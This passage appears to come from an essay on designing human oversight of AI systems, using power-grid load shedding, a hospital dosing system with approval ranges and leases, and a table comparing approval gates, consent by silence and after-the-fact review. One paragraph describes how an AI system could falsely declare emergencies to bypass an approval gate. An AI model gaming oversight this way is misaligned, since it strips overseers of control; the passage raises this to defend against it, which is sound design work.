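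Electricity grids have the same problem on a scale of seconds. If a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the current drops. If nobody restores the balance, more power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid may collapse. Engineers therefore can't guarantee both that the grid won't collapse and that no customer will lose power unless an operator decides so at the time. They settle this conflict months before an emergency, by deciding that automatic relays will disconnect blocks of customers in stages as the frequency falls.

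The hospital can do something similar. The doctor approves a range of doses at the start of the shift, and the system may adjust the dose within that range. If the pressure keeps falling, the system calls the doctor, then a second doctor, then the emergency team. If the dose reaches the top of the range, the system holds it there and keeps calling.

This graded fallback recovers part of each guarantee. The dose stays within the approved range in every run, even if nobody answers. The pressure stays above the limit whenever a dose within the range is enough to hold it there. Otherwise, the fallback gives the doctor more time. Suppose the pressure is 15 units above the limit and falling by two units a minute, so the doctor has seven and a half minutes. If the highest approved dose halves the rate of fall, she has 15 minutes. A doctor who always answers within ten minutes will then be in time,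 when she could have been too late without the fallback.

If the pressure falls faster than that, the fallback may not provide enough time. The hospital must then either keep someone at the bedside, approve a wider range and accept more risk from wrong doses, or not use the system for such patients.

Leases need special care where there is no safe state. If permission to run the drip expired after an hour without renewal, the expiry could kill the patient. The hospital could instead let only the permission to *adjust* the dose expire, so the drip continues at its last setting. Even this may be the wrong choice if the patient's condition is changing quickly.

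If the AI system decides what counts as an emergency, an emergency exception also lets it bypass the approval gate. It could declare an emergency whenever a doctor was slow to respond, then act without approval. The trigger should therefore come from an instrument the system can't influence, such as a separate blood-pressure monitor, just as grid relays respond to the measured frequency.

### What each assumption guarantees for the software company

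For most changes at the software company, the safe state is to leave the change out. The table compares three designs: an approval gate, consent by silence after eight hours, and review after the change has gone in. In each, a request stays in the queue until the reviewer answers it, and the agent continues with other work. The entries about harm assume that the monitor flags the harmful change, the reviewer recognises it as harmful, and her rejection or reversal takes effect.

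In the rows for weak and strong fairness, the overseer's answer counts as one of the system's own steps. If her answer is instead a blocking action, weak and strong fairness guarantee no more about her answers than progress does.

| Assumption | Approval gate | Silence counts as consent after eight hours | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No flagged change goes in without approval | No flagged change goes in within eight hours, or over an objection made in time | Nothing; a harmful change may stay forever |
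| Progress | The agent also keeps working, but a request may wait forever | The agent also keeps working; changes without an objection go in if the timer gets its turn | The agent keeps working, but a harmful change may stay forever |
| Weak fairness | She eventually answers each request, if from some point on she is always able to | She eventually looks at each change under the same condition, perhaps after it has gone in | She eventually reverses each harmful change under the same condition |
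| Strong fairness | She eventually answers each request, even if she goes home every night, as long as she keeps coming back | She eventually looks at each change as long as she keeps coming back, perhaps after it has gone in | She eventually reverses each harmful change as long as she keeps coming back |
| Bounded response within *k* hours | She answers each request within *k* hours, so good changes wait no longer than that | She keeps every harmful change out if *k* is less than eight | She prevents any harm that takes longer than *k* hours plus the time needed for the reversal |
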